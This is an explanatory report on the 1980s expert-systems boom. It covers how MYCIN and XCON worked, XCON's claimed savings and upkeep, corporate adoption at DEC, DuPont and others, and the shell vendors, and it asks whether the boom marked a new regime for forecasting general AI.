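# The 1980s expert-systems boom: was it a regime shift in AI progress?

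## What was the expert-systems boom, and what would make it a new regime?

The expert-systems boom was a surge of investment in artificial intelligence (AI) from about 1980 to 1987. Its product was the expert system, a program that applies rules or facts taken from human specialists to problems in one narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic or configuring a computer. Companies bought these programs, a new industry formed to supply them, and governments in Japan, the United States and Europe funded large research programs. It is still disputed whether AI itself began to progress at a different pace or in a different way, or whether only the money and attention changed.

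The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). Its early showpiece was XCON (research name R1), an expert system that configured computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, responded in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain and the European Community started their own programs. In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by warning of an "AI winter", a lasting fall in AI funding, commercial interest and public attention (Thomas Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land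 vehicle. The winter that followed is usually dated from 1987 to 1993.

### How an expert system works

The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s. A physician described a patient, and the program advised on the likely infection and which antimicrobial drugs to give. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, calls MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems in his *Foreword* to the group's 1984 book about the project. The book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, sets three requirements for such a program: it must solve complex problems at the level of an expert, be understandable to people, and take in new knowledge easily.

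To meet the last two, the designers split the program into two parts. The knowledge base stores production rules, which are if-then statements that specify an action to take when certain conditions hold in the current data. The inference engine chooses and applies the rules, and it contains no medical knowledge.

A rule from SACON, a sister program that ran on MYCIN's engine, shows how the halves fit together. SACON advised engineers on how to set up complicated software for structural analysis. Bennett and Engelmore print its Rule 50 in *Experience Using EMYCIN*. Under that rule, SACON concludes that fatigue is definitely one of the stress behaviors of a part if the material is a metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of between 5 and 30 percent, the stress (on a scale without units) exceeds 0.9, and the load will repeat between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

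MYCIN's engine works mostly backward, from a goal to the data. Suppose the goal is to find the stress behaviors of an aircraft wing. The engine looks up every rule whose conclusion names a stress behavior, including Rule 50. Each of the rule's conditions then becomes a smaller goal. The program derives the stress figure from its own estimates of the loads, and prompts the user for the material and the number of repetitions. The conclusion enters the data, where other rules can use it, only if all four conditions hold. In the sample session that Bennett and Engelmore reproduce, the engineer enters 20,000 repetitions for the wing of a Boeing 747. That is outside the range of Rule 50, so anything SACON concludes about fatigue in that wing has to come from another hand-written rule.

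Rules can also carry degrees of belief. The evidence in a rule may only suggest a diagnosis, and the engine combines such suggestions into a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). SACON did not use degrees of belief because its builders had chosen cautious estimates that they could treat as definite.

Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they said into rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the MYCIN group found it "totally useless" to ask physicians to tell everything they knew, because physicians were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. Discussing particular difficult patients worked much better. On SACON, the knowledge engineer would "play EMYCIN" with the specialist, acting out the engine's backward search by hand and asking for a new rule whenever the chain of rules broke. Test cases then exposed errors, which led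 to more interviews.

Bennett and Engelmore estimated that SACON's first 170 rules took about four hours each, counting the specialist's time and the programming but not meetings, demonstrations and reports. A second program, CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders, took about one hour per rule for some 60 rules. The software tools had improved in between, but CLOT's knowledge came from a third-year medical student and no experienced physician had yet refined it, so the lower figure is for a prototype. Getting knowledge out of people and into rules was slow and costly, and Bennett and Engelmore already described this knowledge-acquisition bottleneck as well known.

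Both programs started from EMYCIN, which is MYCIN with the medical rules taken out. Inference engines without rules were later sold as shells, which customers filled with their own knowledge. The idea goes back at least to *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975), which examined how far MYCIN's method depended on its subject. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* explains that with EMYCIN, the MYCIN group turned its attention from the people who consult such systems to the people who build them. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reported consultation systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

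The engine needed little rework to go from infections to aircraft wings, but none of the rules carried over. Bennett and Engelmore found traces of medicine mainly in the wording of the engine's prompts and advice. The tasks were also more alike than their subjects suggest. SACON and CLOT each asked a user questions and then picked from a list that its builders had fixed in advance, with 36 classes of analysis for SACON and 13 diagnoses for CLOT.

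### From reasoning to knowledge

This design reversed the approach of many AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s, who looked for powerful general methods of reasoning that would need only a modest supply of facts. A general program faced so many possible sequences of steps that it would run out of time and memory long before reaching a sensible decision. One response, popular at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was to shrink the problem to a toy world of blocks on a table. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford instead worked on real problems in narrow fields, relying on what specialists in those fields knew.

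Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of chemical compounds. The Stanford group described it as the first AI program to put specialized knowledge ahead of general problem-solving methods. Newell dated this shift slightly later, to MYCIN. He argued that DENDRAL was still built around a classical search through possible molecules, whereas MYCIN searched so little that one could view it purely as a body of knowledge. By 1983, a leading textbook by Elaine Rich listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of the field's first twenty years.

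Feigenbaum made the stronger claim that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match the decisions of a capable professional. This claim mattered more to investors because, if he was right, a company could copy scarce expertise through some months of interviews.

### What "regime" means to a forecaster

The word comes from attempts to forecast general AI, a system able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. One way to make such a forecast is the outside view, which uses the record of similar cases (the reference class) rather than a detailed model of the case at hand. Davidson (2021) takes this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asks what chance of general AI by some date should be assigned by a person who knew only how much effort had gone into research and that nobody had yet succeeded. In the simplest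 version, each year of effort without success counts as a failed attempt and lowers the estimated chance of success in later years.

Davidson starts counting failures at a "regime start-time", the point before which failures tell us very little about the chance of success afterward. He mainly uses 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of the method by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argues against a start in antiquity because the simple model would then give any ancient year the same odds of producing general AI as the present one. In the rest of this report, a regime is a period in which progress follows one pattern, so that earlier failures tell us little about the chance of success within it.

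A forecaster in 1985 who starts counting in 1956 sees 29 years of failure to build general AI. If the expert-systems boom began a new regime in 1980, the forecaster counts only five years of failure, which barely lower any initial hopes of success. A pattern that has held for those five years also gives some reason to project it over the next five. Davidson does allow for a late start, but he uses 2000, and he finds that the choice of date matters a good deal only for someone who also thought general AI fairly easy at the outset.

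Davidson's regimes concern general AI, but expert systems were narrow by design. Muehlhauser concludes from histories and press coverage of the period that the excitement, too, was mostly about useful narrow programs. The boom could therefore have been a real change in applied computing without giving a reason to restart the count for general AI. It would give such a reason only if the narrow programs were steps toward general AI, with the same method becoming better and broader as people put more into it.

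### Nine indicators

No standard test exists for a new regime in AI. The nine indicators below are this reference's own working list.

1. Paying use in ordinary operations. The evidence to look for is programs that staff rely on in daily work and that firms go on paying for after the trial period. A long list of prototypes and systems "in development" points the other way.
2. Money and new firms. Investment and company formation should run well above their earlier trend, with customers outside the AI business. It counts against a new regime if the suppliers mostly sell tools to research laboratories and to each other.
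3. State programs. Governments that fund the work because earlier results held up, and renew it after review, count in favor. Funding that rests on fear of a rival country is weaker evidence, particularly if it stops when the fear does.
4. People and attention. Memberships, conference attendance and press coverage should climb faster than they were climbing before. A continuation of the old slope is no sign of a break.
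5. Performance that rises predictably with added input. In a new regime builders could say beforehand roughly how much a system would gain from twice the rules, staff or computing power. Shrinking returns, or gains that nobody could foresee, count against.
6. One method that carries over to many tasks. It is a good sign if the method enters a new field with little rework, and a better one if knowledge gathered for the first field makes the second cheaper. If every project begins with an empty rule base, the carry-over is shallow.
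7. Growing computing power behind the leading systems. The best systems of each year should use much more of it than the last, and owe their improvement to it. Leading systems that would gain nothing from a larger machine are evidence against.
8. Demand that finances the next round without subsidy. Relational databases, which became a business at about the same time and also came out of research laboratories and university start-ups, show what a pass looks like: firms such as Oracle grew on what customers paid. Suppliers that need fresh venture capital or government contracts to survive fail this test.
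9. Specialists revising their forecasts of general AI. Researchers would bring their dates forward and cite the new systems as the reason. Forecasts that stay put, or that move on other grounds, count against.

These criteria do not deserve equal weight. Money, state programs and attention can rise on expectation alone, as they did in earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI. Predictable improvement, carry-over between tasks and demand from customers who recoup what they spend are much harder to produce through enthusiasm, and they bear more directly on whether past failures are still informative. Computing power deserves intermediate weight, since a company can buy a bigger machine without getting a better system.

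Expert systems are hard to count because people used the term differently. In March 1984 Newell observed that the label was spreading to any applied program with a vague link to AI and "pretentions of success". Two years later Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, still reserved the term for programs that reach expert-level performance through an explicit representation of knowledge. Companies that report in a survey how many expert systems they own may be using the loose definition, the strict one, or some mixture.

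### Was 1980 a break at all?

In the usual account, AI revived around 1980 after a slump. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damaging report on the field, and the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA tightened its funding at about the same time. The first AI winter followed, usually dated from 1974 to 1980, and then expert systems brought funding back.

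Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates the boom quite differently. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he calls roughly 1975 to 1985 the "boomtimes" of AI. Nilsson grants that basic research had difficulties in the 1970s, but says the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Newell gives a similar date. He wrote in 1984 that expert systems had transformed AI over the previous seven years, which puts the start at about 1977.

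Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), published in *Communications of the ACM*. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Membership doubled between 1969 and 1973, to about 1,241, and then grew to 3,500 by mid-1978, during what were supposedly the darkest years of the winter. By then, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the story of an earlier winter comes more from online summaries than from historical scholarship.

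Memberships and word counts measure interest, though, and the claim of a winter is chiefly about funding. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA contracts may well have suffered, and he points out that their people went on to write the memoirs. The British cuts were real too. His figures rule out a general retreat from AI in the 1970s, but they don't show that funding was easy to get. Nor do they refute the 1980s bubble, which Haigh himself describes as a rapid, government-funded inflation centered on expert systems.

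The disagreement over whether the boom was a new regime shrinks once one specifies which trend is supposed to have changed. Commercial investment took off around 1980, from almost nothing. The number of people interested in AI, however, had already been growing fast for a decade. SIGART grew about 23 percent a year from 1973 to 1978, so growth in the 1980s would have to exceed that rate to count as a change. MYCIN had its rules and inference engine by the mid-1970s, so a forecaster who dates a regime by its technique would have to start this one several years before the investment took off.

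## What did XCON do, what did it save and what did it cost to keep?

DEC let customers put together a VAX minicomputer from a catalogue. By 1979 the catalogue for the first model, the VAX-11/780, listed about 420 components, and a typical order included about 90, including cabinets, disk and tape drives, the circuit boards that control the drives, power supplies and cables. Most of the systems DEC sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked a part the machine needed to run, and others combined incompatible parts. Employees called technical editors checked each order for these faults and drew the diagrams technicians used to assemble the machine.

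DEC had tried several times to do this job with a conventional program and had failed each time. XCON came from John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter). In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, John McDermott attributes the earlier failures to the amount of detailed knowledge the task requires. When he first visited DEC in December 1978, the manager responsible for the problem would not pay for another attempt, so he built a prototype at the university's risk.

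### How the program worked

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes XCON as it stood in April 1980, with 772 rules. Only 480 of them concerned configuration, and the rest did chores such as counting parts and printing the results. A separate database listed about eight properties of each component, such as its voltage and the type of cable it needed. A working memory started empty for each order and filled with the parts ordered, their arrangement so far and a marker for the current subtask.

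The inference engine then repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. Match. The engine compares the rules with working memory and finds every rule whose conditions all hold.
2. Choose. Several rules usually qualify, and often it makes no difference which one goes first. But if the data that satisfy one rule include all the data that satisfy another, plus something more, the engine prefers the more demanding rule.
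3. Act. The engine carries out the chosen rule's actions, which change working memory, so that different rules match on the next cycle.

MYCIN's engine worked backward from a goal. XCON worked forward, from the parts on the order to a finished layout.

Placing a power supply shows why the second step is needed. Suppose XCON has just placed a circuit module in the main cabinet. If the cabinet has room for that module's power supply and the order includes a spare one, a general rule puts the supply in. Another rule also requires that the module connect the processor to a Unibus (one of the channels that link a VAX to its peripheral devices) and that a certain voltage regulator be available. When both rules match, the engine picks the one with more conditions, which installs the regulator along with the supply. If the order contains no such regulator, a third rule adds one to the order. About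 a quarter of the 480 configuration rules dealt with missing parts in this way.

The marker in working memory kept the subtasks in sequence. XCON first checked the order for gross errors, then filled the processor cabinets, then the boxes of circuit boards for peripheral devices, and finished with panels, floor layout and cabling. Each rule's conditions included its subtask, so the cabling rules could not apply while the program was still filling cabinets. Each subtask also had one rule whose only condition was the marker. Because it had the fewest conditions, this rule applied only when no other rule matched, and it then closed the subtask.

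*R1*, a short conference paper that condenses McDermott's longer report, says an average order took 1,056 rule applications. After each rule, about three others could come next. Exploring those branches and backing out of bad ones would have been hopelessly slow, but XCON hardly ever backtracked. McDermott gives two conditions that made this possible. At each step, the facts at hand must be enough to pick an acceptable next move. There must also be an order of decisions in which each one affects only those not yet made. For example, XCON assigned boxes to cabinets before it put boards in the boxes, because a board's permitted position depends on its distance along the Unibus, which depends on where the box is.

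The boards were the exception. They had a preferred sequence, but the space and power in a box were limited, and nobody knew how to solve this kind of packing problem without trial and error. XCON tried the best sequence first, then a slightly worse one if that saved space, then looked for any sequence that fit. If none did, it added another box to the order and started again. McDermott reports that it rarely went through more than two failed sequences. The people who did the job backtracked more than XCON did, especially novices, who often made decisions in the wrong order.

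### One rule in plain English

The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a chapter of course notes, translates a rule from the mature program. It decides whether a particular disk drive can go into a particular cabinet, and it has 14 conditions and five actions. In brief, the rule applies if:

- XCON is at the stage of mounting equipment in containers, and the computer is not one of five named VAX models;
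- no drive of a type that has to go in earlier is still waiting;
- there is an unplaced drive of the type RL02 that needs a cabinet and already has a controller on a Unibus, and no other RL02 still waiting has a controller closer to the processor;
- drive and controller need a cable, the type and quantity of cable match, and neither is connected yet;
- the ordinary Unibus cabinets have no disk space left;
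- a cabinet made only for disks, and not of the variety h9643, is still unused and its top space is free.

XCON then marks the drive as configured and the top space as taken. The drive goes on top because the operator must be able to remove the disk. XCON also records the drive's location and the cable that connects it to its controller, and it writes the labels for the diagram.

None of this is hard to understand, and the Auckland notes call the decisions mind-numbingly trivial. The rule is long because it depends on other rules. Several of its conditions only keep it from applying before other rules have placed more urgent drives or filled better spaces. A maintainer who changed the order in which XCON filled cabinets would have to find and check every rule with conditions like these. In 1980 the average configuration rule had between seven and eight conditions, about half as many as this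 one, but a single example cannot show that rules in general had doubled in length.

### From trial to daily use

The prototype had about 250 rules and took one person about three months to build. McDermott showed it to about 60 DEC employees in April 1979. It handled simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. DEC then agreed to pay, on the understanding that the program would configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly by the end of September. McDermott met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but the program needed 750 rules because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

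DEC tested the program in October and November on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out. If each mistake was in a different order, 38 of the 50 were right the first time, just above the promised 75 percent. The experts were impressed, and in January 1980 XCON went into regular use at one of DEC's assembly plants. The former technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became its "supervisor" and checked every diagram before the technicians saw it.

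From May to December 1980, as XCON spread to all of DEC's assembly plants in the United States, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott sorts the causes into five classes of roughly equal size: errors in the component database, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the data people typed in, and unfounded complaints. Only the first three were faults in the program or its data, so around 24 percent of configurations would have been faulty, about the same share as in the test. But DEC had expected at least 90 percent of orders to come out right soon after the test, and many people there were disturbed. McDermott's explanation is that the test's 50 orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the combinations customers could ask for.

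The program did improve. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* report that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. The notes don't identify who measured the accuracy or define an accurate order, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The volume alone suggests that DEC relied on the program.

XCON's job also grew. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that XCON was unhelpful because it completed incomplete orders, which was one of the main things its designers had built it to do. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the plant preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott and two DEC employees changed the program to configure these orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. Other requests followed, to handle customers' special requirements and real floor plans.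 XCON gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980, of which only about 100 repaired gaps that the problem reports had exposed and the rest handled new duties.

After DEC moved XCON from a PDP-10, an older and larger machine, to a VAX in August 1980, an average order took about 15 minutes of processor time. The target was under two minutes. DEC then rewrote the inference engine in a faster programming language, which cut the time to about 1.5 minutes in timing studies.

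XCON also had a companion system, XSEL, which McDermott's group started at Carnegie-Mellon. XSEL helped sales representatives choose a customer's processor, memory, software, drives and terminals. It then passed this skeleton order to XCON, which added the cabinets, controllers and cables. Stephen Polit, an AI specialist at DEC, recalls that the XCON maintainers had no time for a second system, so DEC had to train other employees to maintain XSEL. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* names several more expert systems that DEC started around 1982, for tasks from chip design to fault diagnosis.

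### The savings

Two estimates of XCON's savings circulate, $25 million and $40 million a year. The Middlesex University notes give the $25 million figure in a passage about XCON's record up to 1986, but introduce it with "it was reckoned" and don't identify who made the estimate.

The larger figure comes from DEC itself. According to the University of Auckland notes, DEC asserted that XCON saved it around $40 million a year in costs "incurred by getting things wrong". Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that DEC boasted of more than $40 million a year from XCON "and a related system", probably XSEL. Both accounts draw on *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989), a retrospective by members of DEC's own expert-systems team, so they do not independently confirm the figure. They also disagree on whether the sum covers one program or two.

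The two accounts also differ on what DEC was counting as savings. Savings from fewer errors would include the cost of shipping a forgotten cable or sending a technician back to a customer's site. The Auckland paper includes recollections of computer installations, not DEC's, that waited weeks for cables nobody had ordered. But Haigh writes that textbooks and magazines of the time mostly credited XCON with ending a long stage of review and testing, which shortened delivery times by months. Earlier delivery also brings in money, but a company's estimate of how much would depend on its assumptions about lost sales and idle stock. Neither account shows how DEC calculated its figure, or whether DEC had already subtracted the cost of running the program.

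So $40 million is best read as an interested party's estimate for XCON and its companion together. A figure of $25 million for XCON alone would be compatible with it, since that figure is earlier and covers less, but these sources don't show that DEC calculated both the same way.

### The upkeep

The rule base grew almost without pause:

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype | McDermott |
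| September 1979 | about 750 | Version for DEC's test | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a first rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all US assembly plants | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 systems made in the US | Polit |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | Mature program | University of Auckland |

Between the last two dates in the table, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 rules and reported that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The increase to more than 10,000 by the following September may be partly due to a change of programming language as well as to new products. An earlier rewrite had the opposite effect. When McDermott's group rewrote XCON in 1980, the count in the table fell by a third, although the new version could do slightly more.

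Most of the changes to XCON's rules came from changes in DEC's products. Each new drive or cabinet needed new rules and could interfere with old ones, whatever method DEC had used. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later program for telephone equipment at AT&T and reports that knowledge about some products changed almost as fast as at DEC. Human technical editors would also have had to keep up with new products.

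The rules themselves were part of the reason each change took so much work. McDermott had noticed the problem as early as 1980. Because he added knowledge piece by piece, as the experts came across mistakes, the first version had accumulated redundant rules and roundabout ways of doing simple things. Rewriting it took four months of labor, and he expected to need more rewrites. In 1987, Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming steadily harder to change. By then DEC had designed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier and was writing a successor, XCON-in-RIME. The 1987 paper assesses how much easier the successor could be to maintain, but it was too early to measure how much work RIME would save in practice because the successor was unfinished.

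One remedy was to divide the rules into modules. Wright and colleagues explain that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so maintainers needed to specialize. For AT&T, they chose a different approach, in which the knowledge base described the products and a general mechanism checked that the descriptions were consistent. That program still used some rules, but did not rely on them for everything.

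DEC's first maintenance group had 12 people by the end of 1980: a manager, three to collect data on components, five to maintain the program and three to fit it into the company's procedures. Most were not AI specialists. Polit reports that they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could take over, and says maintenance is probably the largest cost of any expert system. DEC later trained maintainers through 14 weeks of classes and then a nine-month apprenticeship. Haigh reports that by 1989, 59 technical staff maintained the rules and infrastructure of DEC's internal expert systems, including XCON. That number is often attributed to XCON alone.

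We can roughly check the common claim that maintenance used up XCON's gains by assuming that each of the 59 people cost DEC $100,000 a year in salary, overhead and computer time. This figure is illustrative and does not come from DEC's accounts.

| | Cost of 59 staff | Share of $25 million | Share of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $100,000 each | $5.9 million | 24% | 15% |
| At $200,000 each | $11.8 million | 47% | 30% |

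Each maintainer would have had to cost more than $420,000 a year to wipe out even the smaller savings figure. At $100,000 each, maintenance would have cancelled the savings only if that figure was overstated by a factor of four. The calculation overstates XCON's costs by including staff who also worked on other systems, but it leaves out the original development, the engineers who supplied the knowledge, and the plant staff who checked the output and reported problems. If DEC's $40 million was already net of costs, nothing should be subtracted from it. On these numbers the common claim is probably wrong for DEC, although an independent audit of the savings could still show that it was right.

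Maintenance did threaten to slow DEC down. Wright and colleagues point out that a configurator loses much of its value when customers cannot use it to order a new feature, and that its maintainers have no control over when new products arrive. For DEC, a program that took longer to change every year was a problem even if the company could easily afford the maintainers' wages.

XCON clearly meets the first indicator, paying use in ordinary operations. DEC ran it in its factories from 1980 and, despite a disappointing first year, was still paying to maintain it nine years later.

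### Why configuration suited rules

XCON succeeded on a task with some uncommon advantages. One was that DEC had designed every part in the catalogue, so the relevant facts about each were finite and somebody in the company knew them. Collecting them still took three months of labor, because DEC had no single source for them and had never put many of them in machine-readable form. MYCIN lacked this advantage because it dealt with patients rather than designed parts.

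The work also splits into stages that XCON could complete in a fixed order without backtracking, and each decision depends on a few checkable facts. Mistakes were easy to find because a supervisor reviewed the diagrams and a technician then tried to build the machine. Each reported mistake led to a new or better rule. DEC could therefore start using XCON while it was still wrong about a quarter of the time. McDermott worried that DEC did not fully understand that XCON would always make some mistakes, as human experts do. A company would find that harder to accept where a wrong answer can do lasting harm.

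Volume also mattered, because tens of thousands of orders drew on the same rules and spread the cost of writing them. The task was also mostly the same from one VAX model to the next. In October 1980 two DEC employees extended XCON to a second model, the VAX-11/750, reusing much of what it already contained.

Even within DEC, the choice of machine was partly luck. McDermott and DEC nearly started with the PDP-11, an older line whose configuration problem was essentially the same in the abstract, and which DEC considered more serious. But the PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on combining them were less clear. McDermott later thought that if they had started there, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. He called the VAX task "a perfect size", big enough to be interesting but not so big that it strained the techniques of the day. Nobody involved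 had understood this when they made the choice, and other companies that took XCON as their model had no easy way to tell in advance whether their own problem was more like the VAX's or the PDP-11's.

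## How widely did companies use expert systems, and who made money from them?

By 1988 nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group and was "either using or investigating expert systems", according to a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. That phrase covers both a factory that depended on an expert system every day and a small team with one workstation and no application yet, so the number of AI groups is weak evidence of how widely companies used expert systems.

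### The corporate AI department

A company's AI department looked for tasks in other departments that rules could handle, then built and maintained the programs. Qualified staff were scarce. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience could find lucrative work. Software suppliers also trained their customers' employees. One of them, IntelliCorp, ran "apprenticeship programs" and charged three times the industry average for training, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis that draws on more than twenty interviews with people from the industry. The training had limited effect, since most of the successful programs that used IntelliCorp's software came from its own engineers or from customers they helped closely.

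Companies commonly built expert systems to configure products, schedule work and diagnose faults. IBM's first program, DEFT, diagnosed faults in its large disk drives. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports that DEFT's success made IBM's chairman, John Akers, enthusiastic about expert systems. IBM had 50 systems running when the article appeared, and Herb Schorr, who promoted expert systems within the company, expected the number to double each year for the next few years.

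Some departments could point to savings, but others existed mainly because managers feared missing out. Phillips cites a 1986 study for the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, which found that most executives in banking and finance expected little from expert systems, but that a sizeable share still thought it too risky to stay out. At a 2018 meeting of industry veterans, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brian McCune of the software firm Advanced Decision Systems recalled that chief executives wanted their money back within a year and sometimes within six months. He doubted that the suppliers ever learned to calculate that payback for their clients.

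### Forty systems at DEC, a hundred at DuPont

Russell and Norvig report that DEC's AI group had deployed 40 expert systems by 1988. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 for each system in use. The two estimates of XCON's savings, $25 million and $40 million a year, are 250 and 400 times that per-system figure.

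DuPont's average is suspiciously round. One account of the company's program gives the same $100,000 a year as the typical saving from a system that took one person about a month to build. DuPont may therefore have reached its $10 million by multiplying a rule of thumb by the number of systems, without measuring what each one saved. The $100,000 figure is believable for a small program that spares several people a few hours a week, but it is still the company's own estimate.

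DuPont's systems had to be small and need very little upkeep from specialists to pay off. DEC had 59 maintainers in 1989, or about one and a half per system if it still had 40 systems. At that ratio, DuPont would have needed nearly 150 people for its 100 systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the illustrative figure used above for DEC's maintainers, they would have cost about $15 million, 50% more than the systems saved.

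DuPont's approach could also spread much faster than DEC's. Ed Mahler, who ran DuPont's AI program, told Time that the company had 200 systems in use and would have 2,000 by 1990, and he credited the growth to the falling cost of the technology. If Mahler's number is right, the 200 systems count as use. The 2,000 figure was a forecast by the person whose job was to promote the systems, and the 500 in development may or may not have reached users.

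### Systems in service and systems on paper

American Express had one of the best-known systems after XCON. Its Authorizer's Assistant helped the company decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The supplier, Inference, took six months to build a first prototype with 520 rules. Phillips reports an internal rate of return of 45 to 67 percent, equivalent to earning that much annual interest on the money invested. This figure counts only productivity savings, not any reduction in bad debts. It comes from a 1987 column in *Forbes*, not from American Express's accounts.

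The insurer Travelers used PlanPower, a program that pulled together a client's taxes, investments and other finances and recommended a plan. Travelers had paid a start-up called Applied Expert Systems (Apex) to develop it. Apex delivered a working program after a year and a half and installed it in Travelers offices. Congress then changed the tax code and ended the tax shelters on which much of this financial-planning business depended. Travelers withdrew, and because Apex relied on it for most of its revenue, Apex's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million in a day.

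The airlines show how easily an announced project can be mistaken for a result. Northwest Orient and the computer maker Sperry were developing SeatAdvisor to help the airline get the highest possible price for each seat. Northwest merged with another airline while the program was in production, decided the project was a distraction and stopped it. United Airlines may have done much better. Curt Monash, an analyst who followed the AI suppliers in the 1980s, recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that a United employee told a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system built in-house was earning the airline over $100 million a year. Monash assumed the man had misspoken, though others took him seriously. If the claim was true, United gained more than twice as much as DEC claimed from XCON and its companion, but a remembered conference remark is not enough evidence to establish that.

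Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems of the 1980s went into service. She puts much of the blame on Lisp, the programming language that most of the early suppliers used. An expert system usually needed data from a company's existing databases, and the connection had to be written by a Lisp programmer, who was expensive and hard to find. Phillips mostly interviewed suppliers, investors and other insiders, though, so her evidence is better on large systems built with expensive software than on small ones that customers built for themselves.

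Trade reports of the period give a fuller count, with only a handful of commercial projects in ordinary businesses in 1983, but several hundred medium-sized and large working systems and several thousand small ones by about 1990. These estimates are loose, but they are compatible with Phillips's conclusion if most projects never got past the prototype stage. DuPont, for example, had five systems in development for every one in use.

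Published papers give a lower limit on the number of deployed applications. In 1989 the field's main American association started a conference that accepted only deployed applications, and its first program had 30 papers (Senator 2026, *Implications for AI Research*). Many earlier conference papers had also described applications, but not at the scale needed for deployment. The boom therefore meets the first indicator, paying use in ordinary operations. Reliance on expert systems extended well beyond DEC, although companies tried many more systems than they kept.

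### Four companies that sold shells

The best-known suppliers were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, which the trade nicknamed the Gang of Four. All except Inference grew out of Stanford or Carnegie-Mellon. The funding figures in the table come from Phillips, and the information on what became of the companies comes from Phillips and Senator.

| Company | Founded | Funding by 1986 | Main shell | Major investors | What became of it |
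|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | Lockheed, Ford | Went public in 1995; changed hands in 1999 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | Public shareholders | Moved into other business software; sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | S.1 | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex | Merged around the end of 1988; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
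| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | DEC, Texas Instruments, Boeing | Went public in 1995; the British firm Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |

The funding figures are approximate. IntelliCorp's two share offerings, in 1983 and 1985, brought in $31.7 million by themselves.

IntelliCorp began by selling genetic-engineering software to researchers. That market was too small, and at the end of 1983 the company introduced KEE, a shell that cost $60,000 and at first ran only on specialized workstations. Teknowledge began with consulting, then released M.1, a $12,000 shell for personal computers, in 1984. Its salespeople demonstrated M.1 with a program that chose a wine to go with a meal, which did not impress corporate buyers. When Monash suggested a more serious demonstration, Teknowledge told him it lacked the resources. He later thought he should have seen this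 as a warning that the technology was hard to use. Teknowledge also sold a more powerful shell, S.1, but it was incompatible with M.1, so customers who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite their systems from scratch.

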